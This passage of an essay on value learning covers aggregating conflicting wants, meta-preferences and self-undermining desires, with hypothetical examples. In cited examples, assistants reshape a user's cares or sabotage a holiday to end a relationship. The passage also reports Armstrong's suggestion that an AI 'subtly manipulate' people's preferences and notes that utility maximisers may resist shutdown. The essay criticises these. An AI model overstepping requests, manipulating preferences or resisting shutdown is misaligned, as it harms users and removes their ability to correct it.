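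Looking for a better compromise can matter more than the choice of formula. The man may have more than three options. If he could split each year evenly between the monastery and the city, and half a year in each gave half its score, he would score 5 on each want. With the original scores, that beats the town under every one of these rules.

### Letting each want vote

A system could avoid numerical scales by treating each want as a voter and preferring whichever of two options gets more votes. However, this can produce a cycle even when each want ranks the options consistently.

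May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge by several criteria will often have circular preferences for this reason. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe his experiment, in which 62 college students compared three hypothetical marriage partners:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
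|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth. B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Of the 62 students, 17 had circular preferences, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. If each had been equally likely to have a cycle in either direction, the chance of all 17 matching would have been about 1 in 65,000. May took this as evidence that they preferred whichever candidate was better on most of the criteria. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them in order of intelligence.

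The experiment was informal and the choices were hypothetical. The cycles also have a rival explanation. *Transitivity of preferences* re-examined data from more than 20 studies and argued that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals was lacking, partly because people whose choices vary can look inconsistent without ever holding a circular preference. Suppose a student wavers between three consistent rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, and picks one at random for each question. The student will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The three answers will form May's cycle with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%, and the reverse cycle with probability (1/3)³, or about 4%. May's figure of 17 in 62, or 27%, is close to the 30% that this wavering would produce, so the cycles alone can't show that his students were applying a majority rule.

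A system that applied the rule itself would certainly face the problem. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that if it compared the options two at a time and discarded each loser, the order of comparison would decide the result. If it compared A with C first, it would eliminate A, and B would then beat C. If it started with A and B, C would win. They also note that with twelve options, even a rule requiring a majority of eleven out of twelve criteria can produce a cycle.

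Voting can also go wrong with only two options. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, imagines a voter who compares two candidates, X and Y, using five criteria on each of three issues:

| Criterion | Foreign policy | Social policy | Education policy | Wins most issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant education | X | X | Y | X |
| Experience | X | Y | X | X |
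| Negotiating skill | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Political network | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Wins most criteria** | Y | Y | Y | |

X wins by three to two if the voter settles each criterion first, but Y wins all three issues if they settle each issue first. Nurmi concludes that the voter may reasonably have no preference between the candidates. Counting all fifteen cells equally would favour Y by nine to six, but the voter would have to decide that the groups don't matter. Armstrong's procedure involves a related choice when it groups similar partial preferences, because a group may count once or in proportion to its size.

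### Arrow's conditions within one mind

Majority voting is not unusually badly designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains that, except in the simplest cases, no procedure for combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved. With at least three options, these conditions require a rule to do the following:

- accept any combination of individual rankings;
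- produce a complete ranking with no cycles;
- rank one option above another if every voter does;
- avoid giving one voter the power to settle every comparison;
- compare any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, challenged the common assumption among economists and philosophers that one person's choices avoid the difficulties of group choice. *Multiple Utility Concepts* (Musialik and Musialik, 2019) explains his view that a person whose values rank the options differently faces a problem with the same structure as a group whose members disagree. Arrow's proof works for any set of rankings, including those of May's candidates by intelligence, looks and wealth. But a condition that is reasonable for combining citizens' rankings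 may be less reasonable for combining rankings by one person's criteria.

Agreement carries over easily. If the man cares only about quiet and excitement, he should prefer a home that is both quieter and more exciting than another. The requirement to accept any combination of rankings also mostly carries over, because a system will keep encountering new options and can't assume that a person's criteria will rank them in a convenient pattern. The ban on a dictator is harder to justify, because a person may sensibly base every food choice on health, even though it would be unfair for one citizen to decide everything. The 21 students who ranked partners by intelligence may have done something similar.

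Independence is probably the easiest condition to give up. It excludes information about how strongly each voter feels, which is hard to compare between people. But one person can sometimes compare the strength of their own wants by saying how much noise they would put up with to live near a theatre, and a weighted sum uses this information. Giving up independence can have odd effects, though, if the system scales each want so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The monastery and city then tie with totals of 1 each. If a hermitage becomes available that scores 20 for quiet and 0 for excitement on the original scales, the monastery's quiet score falls to 0.5 and the city beats it, although neither place has changed.

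Schwartz (1970), in *On the possibility of rational policy evaluation*, applied Arrow's problem to individual decisions and attributed it to a different condition, the requirement of a complete ranking without cycles. A utility function requires the same kind of ranking, so on this view the problem starts with requiring a system to have a utility function.

Kavka's own model has no overall ranking. It treats a person as several decision-makers, each pursuing one value, and the person's choice as the outcome of a game between them. Musialik and Musialik think this could explain how people choose between values that have no common measure, because players in a game don't need one. The model is more useful for explaining what people do than for deciding how to help them. One of Kavka's examples is an internal prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and all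 end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A system that accepted the outcome as the person's preference could lock in a result that none of the person's values favours.

### Keeping only comparisons that choices never contradict

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach in 2009. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold in every circumstance the system has observed, such as different times of day or arrangements of the cafeteria counter.

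Suppose the man picks the monastery when he is tired and the city when he is restless, and never picks the town when either is available. The system then ranks both the monastery and the city above the town, but does not rank them against each other. It does not determine which mood reveals what he really wants.

The method also avoids cycles, as long as the system has seen the person choose from larger sets as well as pairs. If the method ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A, any choice from all three would contradict one of those rankings. For example, one of May's 17 students might choose A when offered all three candidates. The method would then rank A above B and B above C, and would leave A and C unranked relative to each other, because the student chose C when offered only those two but A when offered all three.

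This caution may leave a system with little to go on once it has watched someone for long enough in enough moods, because each new observation can remove a comparison but can never add one that an earlier choice has contradicted. Bernheim and Rangel allow the system to discard choices that outside evidence shows to be mistakes, as when someone misunderstood what was on offer. That recovers some comparisons, but the system then has to tell mistakes from real conflicts. For the woman with the alarm, running and sleeping would stay unranked unless the system had grounds for discarding her evening choice or her morning one.

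### Following the person or following their parts

All these rules assume that the system should combine the person's wants afresh, but people already combine their own wants, however badly, whenever they act. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue in *The self-unalignment problem* that AI researchers often overlook the difference between a person's separate wants and the result of combining them. In their simple model, a person consists of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns those goals into actions. A system could align itself with the parts or with the mechanism's output, and the two can conflict.

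Kulveit and Hadshar give an example of following the output in which someone asks an AI assistant to make them more productive at work. The assistant notices that friends, family, sport and art take up the person's attention, and makes the person stop caring about them. This does what the person asked but harms several of their other wants. Kulveit and Hadshar add that a capable system could learn how the person reaches decisions and alter that process to win more approval.

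Following the parts can go wrong in the opposite direction. Someone asks the assistant to find a nice holiday destination for them and their partner. After simulating years of the person's inner debates, the assistant concludes that the person is staying in the relationship only because they fear living alone, so it books somewhere horrible to bring on a break-up. The assistant may be right about the parts, but it has overruled the decision the person made.

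A third approach is to train a large model to represent the whole person, including the parts and how they reach decisions. Kulveit and Hadshar object that some values may be harder to represent or compute than others. Making the model more powerful could then strengthen some values relative to the rest, and the result might depend more on how the model developed than on what the person wanted.

They also consider having the parts bargain under better conditions, and cite a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several players with different beliefs. The theorem covers Pareto optimal policies, under which no player can do better by its own estimate unless another does worse. Over time, such a policy must give more priority to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Each player expects its own predictions to come true, so each would accept less influence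 if those predictions fail in return for more if they succeed.

Suppose the man's wants for quiet and excitement start with equal weight, and treat each as a player with its own beliefs. If the quiet part gave a 60% chance to what happens each day and the excitement part gave it 30%, the quiet part would have twice the weight of the excitement part after one day and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much after ten. The man would get an almost entirely quiet life because the quiet part was better at forecasting, which is unrelated to how much he wants excitement. Kulveit and Hadshar call this outcome "somewhat cruel". The effect disappears if the parts share beliefs, as they do in Kulveit and Hadshar's simple model, so its importance depends on whether a person's wants have separate beliefs about the world.

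The argument rests on examples rather than experiments, and both assistants do far more than anyone asked of them. An assistant that could only suggest hotels would have fewer ways to end a relationship. Such limits would prevent the worst results, but the assistant would still have to choose between the resort the person always books and the one that would satisfy more of their wants.

### Whether the system needs one ranking

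Armstrong's argument from stability is a reason to give a system one complete ranking even though people don't have one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against this, using the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a materially secure country with no political freedom. If the person considered the options exactly equal, an extra $10 for moving should decide the matter. Few people torn between freedom and security would decide on that basis, which suggests that they haven't ranked the two options. The paper also cites experiments that have found incomplete preferences.

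An incomplete ranking could still be a weakness if it exposed the system to exploitation. Suppose a system holds A and has no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B and then B for the worse version, ending up with something it likes less than what it started with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes Elliott Thornley's reply that the system can avoid this by never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the worse version because it had already given up A.

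This answers the charge that incomplete preferences make a system exploitable, but it only partly answers Armstrong. A system can be safe from bad trades and still change its preferences when it modifies itself. However, Armstrong says only that utility functions *seem* much more stable. Stability is also worth having only if the function is a good one. If a person has no exchange rate between freedom and security, the procedure has to supply one, and a stable system would keep acting on a trade-off the person never made.

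*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives two reasons to leave such gaps. A system that ranks everything might steer someone towards a career or a form of society before they had developed their own view. Systems that maximise a utility function may also seek power or resist being switched off, which is dangerous if the function is wrong. The paper suggests that a system could have complete preferences within each task but none between tasks, so that it would work on what it was asked to do without trying to influence what people ask for next. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

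Armstrong's procedure is more convincing for choices where the person already makes trade-offs. A man who has decided to live in the town can probably say how much extra rent he would pay for a quieter street, and a system could use his answers to score every flat there. He may not be able to say how he would trade the monastery against the city, and the system would then need a way to act without ranking them.

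## Using a person's wants about their own wants

Someone who can't say how they would trade one want off against another may still have a view about the wants themselves. The smoker mentioned earlier wants a cigarette and also wants to be rid of the craving. A value-learning system could use that second want, a meta-preference, to decide between the cigarette and the smoker's health.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's urge to smoke has a weight of 6 and their desire for health has a weight of 4. A system that compares only these two favors smoking. If the system halves the urge's weight to 3 because the person wishes to be rid of it, the system favors health.

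The system should halve the urge to smoke only if the smoker has a reason besides health for wanting to lose it. If their only reason is that smoking damages their lungs, the system has already counted that in the 4 for health, and halving the urge would count it twice. Hating being controlled by a habit would be a separate reason.

### Second-order desires

In a 1971 article, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made people's wants about their own wants central to his account of what a person is. Sider defines the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order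 volitions a "wanton", because they don't care which desires move them to act.

Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no wish to act on it. A system that learned only that the doctor "wants to want the drug" might wrongly give more weight to taking it. An unwilling addict has the craving and also a second-order volition, which is a want for a different desire to determine what they do. If the addict takes the drug anyway, their will is not the one they want, and Frankfurt therefore considers it unfree.

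Richard Jeffrey brought the idea into the theory of rational choice with "Preference among Preferences", an article in The Journal of Philosophy's *Preference and Probability* (1974), a double issue. He allowed a preference to be one of the things a person ranks. If A ≻ B means that the person prefers A to B, the smoker's state is:

smoking ≻ abstaining

(abstaining ≻ smoking) ≻ (smoking ≻ abstaining)

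The two lines are consistent because the first ranks actions and the second ranks preferences. Repeating this step can produce third-order preferences, and so on.

Some philosophers have since argued that even a minimally rational person must prefer the preferences they already have. One reason is that preferences guide actions. If the smoker prefers smoking all things considered, losing that preference would lead them to abstain, and they rank abstaining lower. The smoker could answer that the craving is unpleasant in itself, or that the first line records an urge rather than an overall judgement. Even then, the two lines describe the conflict but don't settle whether the smoker should have the cigarette.

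### How Armstrong's procedure uses meta-preferences

Armstrong turned wants about wants into numbers in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), an early version of his procedure for combining wants. He aimed for an adequate result and thought people had been looking for one that was too elegant. An adequate result had to avoid outcomes that would be disastrous by the person's current values. It also had to reflect any strong value or meta-value, unless the person's other values strongly opposed it.

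The system weights each statement the person might accept, such as "I like eating bacon", from 0 to 100 by how strongly they accept it. It also works out each statement's endorsement of each reward and of each other statement, from −1 for full disapproval to 1 for full approval. A reward's weight is the sum, over all statements, of the statement's weight times its endorsement of that reward. For example, someone might accept "I like eating bacon" at 60 and "I want to keep slim" at 40. If each statement's endorsement is 1 for its own reward and 0 for the other, the system maximises 60 × bacon + 40 × slimness.

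Armstrong distinguishes disapproving of a want from wanting the opposite. Someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" wants slimness to matter less but doesn't want to be fat. Such a statement can therefore reduce the importance assigned to slimness to zero, but not below zero.

People also have no view yet on many questions. Armstrong's example is liposuction, which would let someone eat bacon and stay slim. The person might oppose it if its description begins "lazy people can cheat by" and accept it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by". Armstrong would average the weight the person would give to liposuction across futures in which they had thought about it without undue influence from the AI. This averaging would also reduce the weight of wants the person would predictably abandon. He acknowledged that the choice of futures was vitally important and that he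 had not yet worked it out.

Statements that endorse or oppose each other can form loops. To handle them, Armstrong sets every statement's endorsement of itself to zero and then considers the statements in every possible order. In each order, the first statement keeps its weight, and earlier statements raise or lower the weights of later ones, but never below zero. Each statement's final weight is its average over all orders.

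Suppose someone's ambition and their wish for a quiet life each have a weight of 6, and each comes with full disapproval of the other. If ambition is considered first, its weight stays at 6 and the other's falls to 0. The reverse happens in the opposite order. Averaging the two orders gives each a weight of 3.

This method always gives an answer, but it can weaken meta-preferences. Suppose the smoker's wish to be rid of the urge has a weight of 3 and counts fully against the urge. The wish lowers the urge from 6 to 3 in the half of the orders where it comes first, but the urge stays at 6 in the other half. The urge's average weight is 4.5, which is more than the 4 for health, so the smoker gets the cigarette.

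Armstrong's 2019 version instead puts the meta-preferences in one order and lets each refer only to those below it. The system can then work from the top down without returning to a weight it has already settled. The smoker's wish always lowers the urge to 3, so health outweighs it. A higher meta-preference doesn't always prevail, because the size of its adjustment depends on how strongly the person holds it. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular person.

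The order is also meant to stop wants from strengthening or undermining themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a system that favoured simple preferences because of it would also strengthen it. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so favouring complex preferences because of it could weaken it. Armstrong lets people influence the procedure, for example by asking for extra weight on simple preferences, but he starts from a fixed default method so that there is always some way to combine their requests.

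### Wants that refer to themselves

The ordering leaves out wants that refer to themselves, and some of these have no consistent answer. Suppose someone tells an assistant to count a request if and only if the assistant is not counting it. If the assistant counts the request, it should be ignoring it, and if it ignores the request, it should be counting it.

Wants that change their own weight by degrees are often easier to handle. For example, someone might want their wishes about themselves to matter less, which is itself a wish about themselves. Suppose this want starts at weight *w*₀ and lowers itself by *k* times its current weight. A consistent weight *w* must satisfy *w* = *w*₀ − *kw*, which gives:

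*w* = *w*₀/(1 + *k*)

If a want raises itself in the same way, *w* = *w*₀ + *kw*, and for *k* below 1 the solution is:

*w* = *w*₀/(1 − *k*)

A system could also look for the answer by updating repeatedly, putting each new weight back into the rule. This illustration uses an invented starting weight of 6:

| Effect on itself | *k* | Consistent weight | Repeated updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers | 0.5 | 4 | 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, … settles at 4 |
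| Lowers | 1 | 3 | 6, 0, 6, 0, … never settles |
| Lowers | 2 | 2 | 6, −6, 18, −30, … swings ever wider |
| Raises | 0.5 | 12 | 6, 9, 10.5, 11.25, … settles at 12 |
| Raises | 1 | None | 6, 12, 18, 24, … grows without limit |
| Raises | 2 | None | 6, 18, 42, 90, … grows without limit |

When a want lowers itself, updating settles only if *k* is below 1, but a consistent weight exists for every *k* in the table. The system can find that weight by solving the equation or, in these examples, by moving only halfway towards each new value.

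A want that raises its own weight is more dangerous. When *k* is 1 or more, updating more carefully can't help, because the weight has no finite value to settle at. When *k* is 2, for example, the formula gives −6, but the weight keeps growing and never approaches it. "This wish should matter more than anything else" could start with a tiny weight and eventually overwhelm every other want. Armstrong's ban on self-endorsement prevents this, but it ignores part of what the person said.

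Armstrong thought that formal paradoxes of this kind could probably be solved with some version of logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to statements that a reasoner has not proved or disproved. He was more worried about how people would react to the result.

### When people reject the values a machine gives them

Many people dislike being told what they want. In 2018, under the heading "You're not the boss of me!", Armstrong predicted that many would reject a value-learning system's account of their values on principle. He was not sure how much this mattered. If someone would object equally to every answer, the objection gives no reason to choose one over another, but if they would object to some more than others, the system can look for the one they mind least.

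By 2019, he considered this tendency more worrying in practice than the formal paradoxes. It resembles a preference to reject any utility function that a procedure produces, and he thought almost everyone has it to some degree. People may object to having the answer imposed on them rather than to its content. For example, a woman who gives generously to charity might resent a machine for telling her that generosity is her deepest value.

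Armstrong expected that an AI would not forcibly rewrite people to accept its answer, because their other preferences would stop it. He also suggested, crediting the researcher Tim Genewein, that people could help build the utility function. The AI might produce a first version and refine it by talking with the person. More contentiously, he added that if people were confident the function was fairly safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" the person's preferences towards it.

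When a reader asked why anyone would want this, Armstrong answered that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that people who were told their true preferences would probably insist that the real ones were subtly different. The reader then asked why the system shouldn't let people rebel and change the function if they thought they wanted to. The reader argued that people might learn that being capricious did not serve them well, and that if they discovered the manipulation, they might rebel more and trust the system less.

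Armstrong's case for manipulation also assumes that the system can tell contrariness from a justified complaint. Someone who says "that isn't what I want" may have found an error. If the AI nudges them into agreeing, their agreement is no longer evidence that the function is right. The nudge also fits badly with Armstrong's precautions against creating new preferences. Building the function with the person seems better because they can still correct it by objecting.

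A person's wish to agree with the system can also cause problems. Armstrong imagined a person who will end up giving a certain value a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The system sets the weight to the average, 5, so the person will disagree with it whichever weight they settle on. If they dislike disagreeing with the system, it has a reason to steer them towards 5.

### Whether a higher want has special authority

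A system that changes the weight of an urge because of the person's wish about that urge assumes that the wish deserves this role. Gary Watson questioned this assumption in *Free Agency* (1975). He argued that Frankfurt's second-order volitions are just more desires, with no special standing in a conflict between desires. Suppose a woman was taught as a child that resting is lazy and now wishes she didn't want to rest. Her desire to rest may deserve more respect than that wish.

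Armstrong can accept much of this. In his procedure, a meta-preference has its own weight, and a weak one may change very little. But a meta-preference still changes the weights of other wants, while they don't change its weight. That difference needs some justification beyond the meta-preference being a want about a want.

Some philosophers argue that second-order preferences matter only for actions that would change or maintain first-order ones. On this view, a smoker's wish to be free of the craving would be a reason to offer help with quitting, but not to withhold today's cigarette, since the craving would remain. A system therefore has good reason to ask whether the smoker wants to be rid of the craving or wants not to act on it. If they have the second wish, a second-order volition, refusing the cigarette does give them what they want.

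June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project gives much more authority to the standards people use when they reflect. Ku's formal account, introduced in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the system looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal processes, describes its behaviour compactly and interprets the person charitably. This algorithm has a first-order utility function for choosing actions and higher-order ones for deciding what to value or how to decide.

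Ku's system then tries to work out what the person would value if they made better decisions by their own higher-order standards. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), Ku first tried to extract those standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think the brain was too messy for this. The later version simulates all possible continuations of the person and combines their utility functions. A continuation counts for more if it better satisfies the person's standards, if its values have changed less for unrelated reasons, and if it is more likely.

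The two approaches can give different results for the same person. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku says that conscious desires and first-order views don't matter much unless people's reflective standards endorse them. In Armstrong's procedure, a strong love can count heavily even when a weakly held standard opposes it, while Ku's approach would give that love little weight unless the person's standards supported it.

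A reader asked Ku how to recognise a distortion, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku replied that distortions are changes in value that don't come from satisfying higher-order standards. This answer is clear, but it depends on identifying the standards correctly. Ku's system does this partly by assuming that people are coherent and rational, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. Ku has written the theory as computer code, but the code is meant for an infinitely powerful computer and is hard to test on real ones. The code therefore makes the theory precise but doesn't show that the theory gives good answers for real people.

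### More than one stable answer

Kulveit and Hadshar object in *The self-unalignment problem* that naive attempts to use meta-preferences only move the conflict up a level. The system must now choose between equilibria, which are combinations of preferences and meta-preferences that stay the same after acting on each other. The two suspect that people have many such equilibria, possibly infinitely many.

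This could happen to the person torn between ambition and a quiet life. Each want starts with a weight of 6 and loses as much as the other currently has. Every pair of non-negative weights that adds up to 6 is then equally stable, including 6 and 0, 5 and 1, and 0 and 6. Armstrong's averaging gives 3 and 3, but nothing in the person's wants favours that pair over the others.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment that he had come to accept this. He thought that many of the equilibria would be good, and that any process claiming to find a unique one must favor some outcomes over others somewhere. In his view, people should build a reasoning process that they trust by their own standards and accept where it leads. Kulveit answered that having several equilibria worried him less than the risk that people who didn't understand the process they had set up would reach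 a bad outcome. He would expect reasonable results from humans deliberating for a very long time, but would not trust a series of increasingly powerful language models to do the same.

The two are closer than they first appear, since both aim for a process that people have good reason to trust. In a comment on *The self-unalignment problem*, Micah Carroll, who studies how AI systems influence preferences, wrote that aligning a system with meta-preferences might work for "most of the way" before running into the same conceptual limits as aligning it with preferences. That seems plausible for the smoker, who has one clear wish about one urge. But the ambitious person's meta-preferences conflict as much as their wants do, so consulting those meta-preferences doesn't reduce the conflict.

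### Locking in unexamined meta-preferences

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected in a 2019 exchange with Armstrong that many people have bad meta-preferences. A system that used these to settle people's values could make their mistakes permanent before anyone understood how to reason well about philosophical questions. People with different meta-preferences may reach different values, and if there are moral truths, they can't all be right. Dai would have worried less about using the procedure on a careful moral philosopher such as William MacAskill.

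The woman who is ashamed of resting, for example, might outgrow her shame in a few years, but a fixed utility function would keep lowering the weight of rest.

Armstrong replied that he would give such people's preferences more weight than their meta-preferences, and that he was working on meta-preferences that people hold confidently but ignorantly. He also said he would defer to a particular moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it. Giving preferences more weight would help the woman, because her desire to rest would count for more than her shame. But the system would need something other than her current meta-preferences to learn that the shame was the mistake.

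Dai hoped that researchers might find a way of doing philosophy that most philosophically sophisticated people would recognise as right. Failing that, Dai wanted global coordination to prevent competition from forcing an early choice. Another participant pointed out that people must at some point hand control to a framework they have specified in advance, even if it is a framework for improving frameworks. That weakens the case for waiting until every question is settled, but the first framework need not be permanent. Armstrong suggested that people might accept having their current values satisfied less efficiently in return for being able to keep changing them.

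## Outcomes that remove the wish for them

Some wants change once a person gets what they asked for. In Yudkowsky's banana case, the person wants a banana only if they don't get one. A smoker, by contrast, still has the same wants after getting a cigarette.

We can analyse this by letting the person's ranking depend on the outcome they get. Let B stand for having a banana and N for having none, and let the small letter show which outcome has come about:

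N ≻ᴮ B

B ≻ᴺ N

An outcome is stable if the person still ranks it first once it has come about. If someone wants a banana whenever they don't have it, and wants to be without it whenever they do, neither outcome is stable. A servant who follows each new wish will keep bringing the banana and taking it away without ever finishing, even though each swap is an improvement by the person's wishes at that moment.

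This differs from the circular preferences of the coffee drinker or the professor because, at any one moment, the person ranks the two outcomes consistently. A utility function could represent the ranking at either moment, but no single function fits both.

With two outcomes, four patterns are possible:

| With a banana, the person prefers | Without one, the person prefers | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
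| Banana | Banana | Banana |
| No banana | No banana | No banana |
| No banana | Banana | Neither |
| Banana | No banana | Both |

The last row describes a self-fulfilling want. For example, someone who takes up sailing may come to love it, but would never have missed it if they had stayed ashore. Whichever outcome a system brings about, this person will approve of it afterwards. A rule of choosing the stable outcome therefore doesn't settle either case, because the sailor has two stable outcomes and the banana eater has none.

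### When a choice changes the evidence

The same pattern appears in decision problems where the person's wants never change. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a famous one in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in the city where a very reliable method predicts he will be. Whichever city he chooses, his choice is good evidence that Death will be there, so the other city looks better.

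Richard Jeffrey, who wrote about preferences among preferences, also proposed a test for such decisions. A decision is ratifiable if, assuming the person has made it, no other option looks better. Choosing either city fails this test because the other city then looks better.

*Death in Damascus*, an online entry on the problem, shows how this can cost money. It considers a reasoner that judges each act by what the act would cause and doesn't update its beliefs while deciding. If this reasoner starts out thinking that Death is probably in Damascus, it chooses Aleppo, expects to live, and pays $1 for a ticket worth $11 if it survives. It then realises that, because it chose Aleppo, Death is probably there, and it sells the ticket back for one cent. A reasoner that instead keeps revising its choice until it finds a ratifiable one never stops.

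*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) examines theories on which what a person ought to do, given their beliefs, can depend on what they believe they will do. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* traces this dependence to Gibbard and Harper's article and later work by Brian Skyrms. When Death goes to the city where he predicts the man will be, the man's decision is self-frustrating, because making it gives him a reason against it. If Death instead went to the city where he predicted the man would *not* be, either decision would be self-reinforcing.

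The man's choice changes his evidence about where Death will be, but he wants to live whichever city he chooses. A friend who had seen the prediction could tell him which city was safe. The banana eater may know exactly how the banana will taste and how they will feel afterwards, and will still prefer whichever outcome they don't have. A helper can solve a problem of evidence by getting more information, but more information about the banana eater would only confirm that they will complain.

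Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, propose that a reasoner should choose the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best result, rather than the physical act that would. A servant could similarly compare whole policies instead of single swaps. The person will complain whether the servant brings the banana once, never brings it or swaps on request, but the first two policies avoid endless fetching.

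### Tossing a coin

The man in Damascus can improve his chances by choosing a city with a coin toss that Death can't predict, since Death will then be in the wrong city half the time. The servant might also leave the banana to chance. Suppose the strength of the person's desire for a banana is 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that they will get one. The desire is 1 when they have no chance of getting a banana, and −1, a wish not to have one, when they are certain to get it. At *p* = 1/2 the desire is 0, and the person doesn't want the servant to raise or lower the chance.

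That balance lasts only until the coin lands. The probability is then 1 or 0, and the person wants the opposite of what they have. The man in Damascus gains from the coin because he will be glad if he escapes, but the banana eater will be unhappy with either result.

Some goods allow a more lasting balance. Suppose the person's desire for more falls in the same way with the *share* of the banana on their plate. Half a banana then leaves them wanting neither more nor less, and unlike a coin toss, it doesn't later turn into all or nothing. A servant should therefore look for intermediate outcomes, such as a smaller portion or a part-time job, before using a coin. But this works only if the desire changes gradually, since no portion is stable if the person objects both to having even a crumb of banana and to having none.

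### Choosing the smaller regret

If every outcome brings some regret, the servant can choose the one that brings the least. Suppose the person would regret having the banana with a strength of 2 and not having it with a strength of 5. The servant should then give them the banana. Tossing a coin would do worse, because if the servant gives the banana with probability *p*, the expected regret is 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 3*p*, which is lowest when *p* = 1.

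This rule requires the 2 and the 5 to be on the same scale, but the person would report them in different states of mind. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, an economic theory of tastes that depend on past consumption, compares the general problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length changes with the table. If going without a banana makes the person exaggerate threefold, the 5 should count as about 1.7, which is less than 2, so the servant should withhold the banana. The servant could ask the person in each state how much they would pay to swap, but their attitude to money might change as well.

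The length of the regret may matter too. *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow, 2009) describes a standard theory of well-being in which the weight of a satisfied or frustrated desire is its intensity multiplied by its duration. If missing the banana bothers the person at intensity 5 for one hour, and having it bothers them at intensity 2 for four hours, the totals are 5 and 8, so the servant should again withhold it. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) notes that philosophers who hold such theories disagree about whether duration matters directly.

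Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, discusses a case with higher stakes. Someone considering marriage knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. Here are some invented ratings of the two lives:

| Life the person leads | Rating of that life | Rating of the other life | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Unmarried | 3 | 4 | 1 |

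The least-regret rule recommends staying unmarried. Bykvist answers that the only feelings that count are those a person has about a life while leading it. On that view, the servant should ignore the 8 and the 4, because each is a rating of a life the person isn't living. That leaves 6 for marriage and 3 for staying single, so the person should marry.

Bykvist's answer seems better for these numbers. The married person regrets more only because they imagine single life so favourably, and the single person regrets less partly because they don't think much of either life. But his answer still compares ratings by the married person and the unmarried person, who judge the two lives differently. It also doesn't make marriage stable, because a system that chose marriage for this reason and then went back to following the person's current wishes would soon be helping them divorce.

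The other responses help little here. Flipping a coin would leave the person either married or unmarried, and unhappy either way. Living together without marrying might work as a halfway outcome, if the person would be content with it.

### Looking for a steadier want

The complaint about the banana may reflect a want for variety. Von Weizsäcker describes someone who wants fish after a few days of meat, and meat again after a few days of fish. From day to day, this person seems to turn against whatever they have been eating, but over a longer period they steadily want variety, which a cook can provide by alternating the two. Hunger works similarly, since a meal removes it and it returns a few hours later. In both cases, von Weizsäcker avoids the apparent contradiction by measuring consumption over a period long enough to include the whole cycle.

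Another person may enjoy pursuing something more than having it. A record collector might lose interest in each rare album as soon as it arrives and start looking for the next. An assistant that bought every album on the list in one afternoon would satisfy all the stated wants but ruin the hobby. The collector might much prefer to hear a rumour that a shop in Leeds has one of the albums.

A servant can test such interpretations by acting on them. The person probably did want variety if they are content with a banana every other day, but probably not if they complain about getting one on Monday and about not getting one on Tuesday.

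Without such a test, reinterpretation is too easy. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many different wants can explain the same behaviour. Skow makes a similar point about people who seem to want to harm themselves, since some other desire will always fit what they do and believe. The servant needs evidence that the steadier want belongs to the person and isn't just a convenient description that makes the complaint disappear. Reinterpretation also works poorly for Bykvist's case, because few people can keep switching between being married and unmarried.

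### When expectations make an outcome stable

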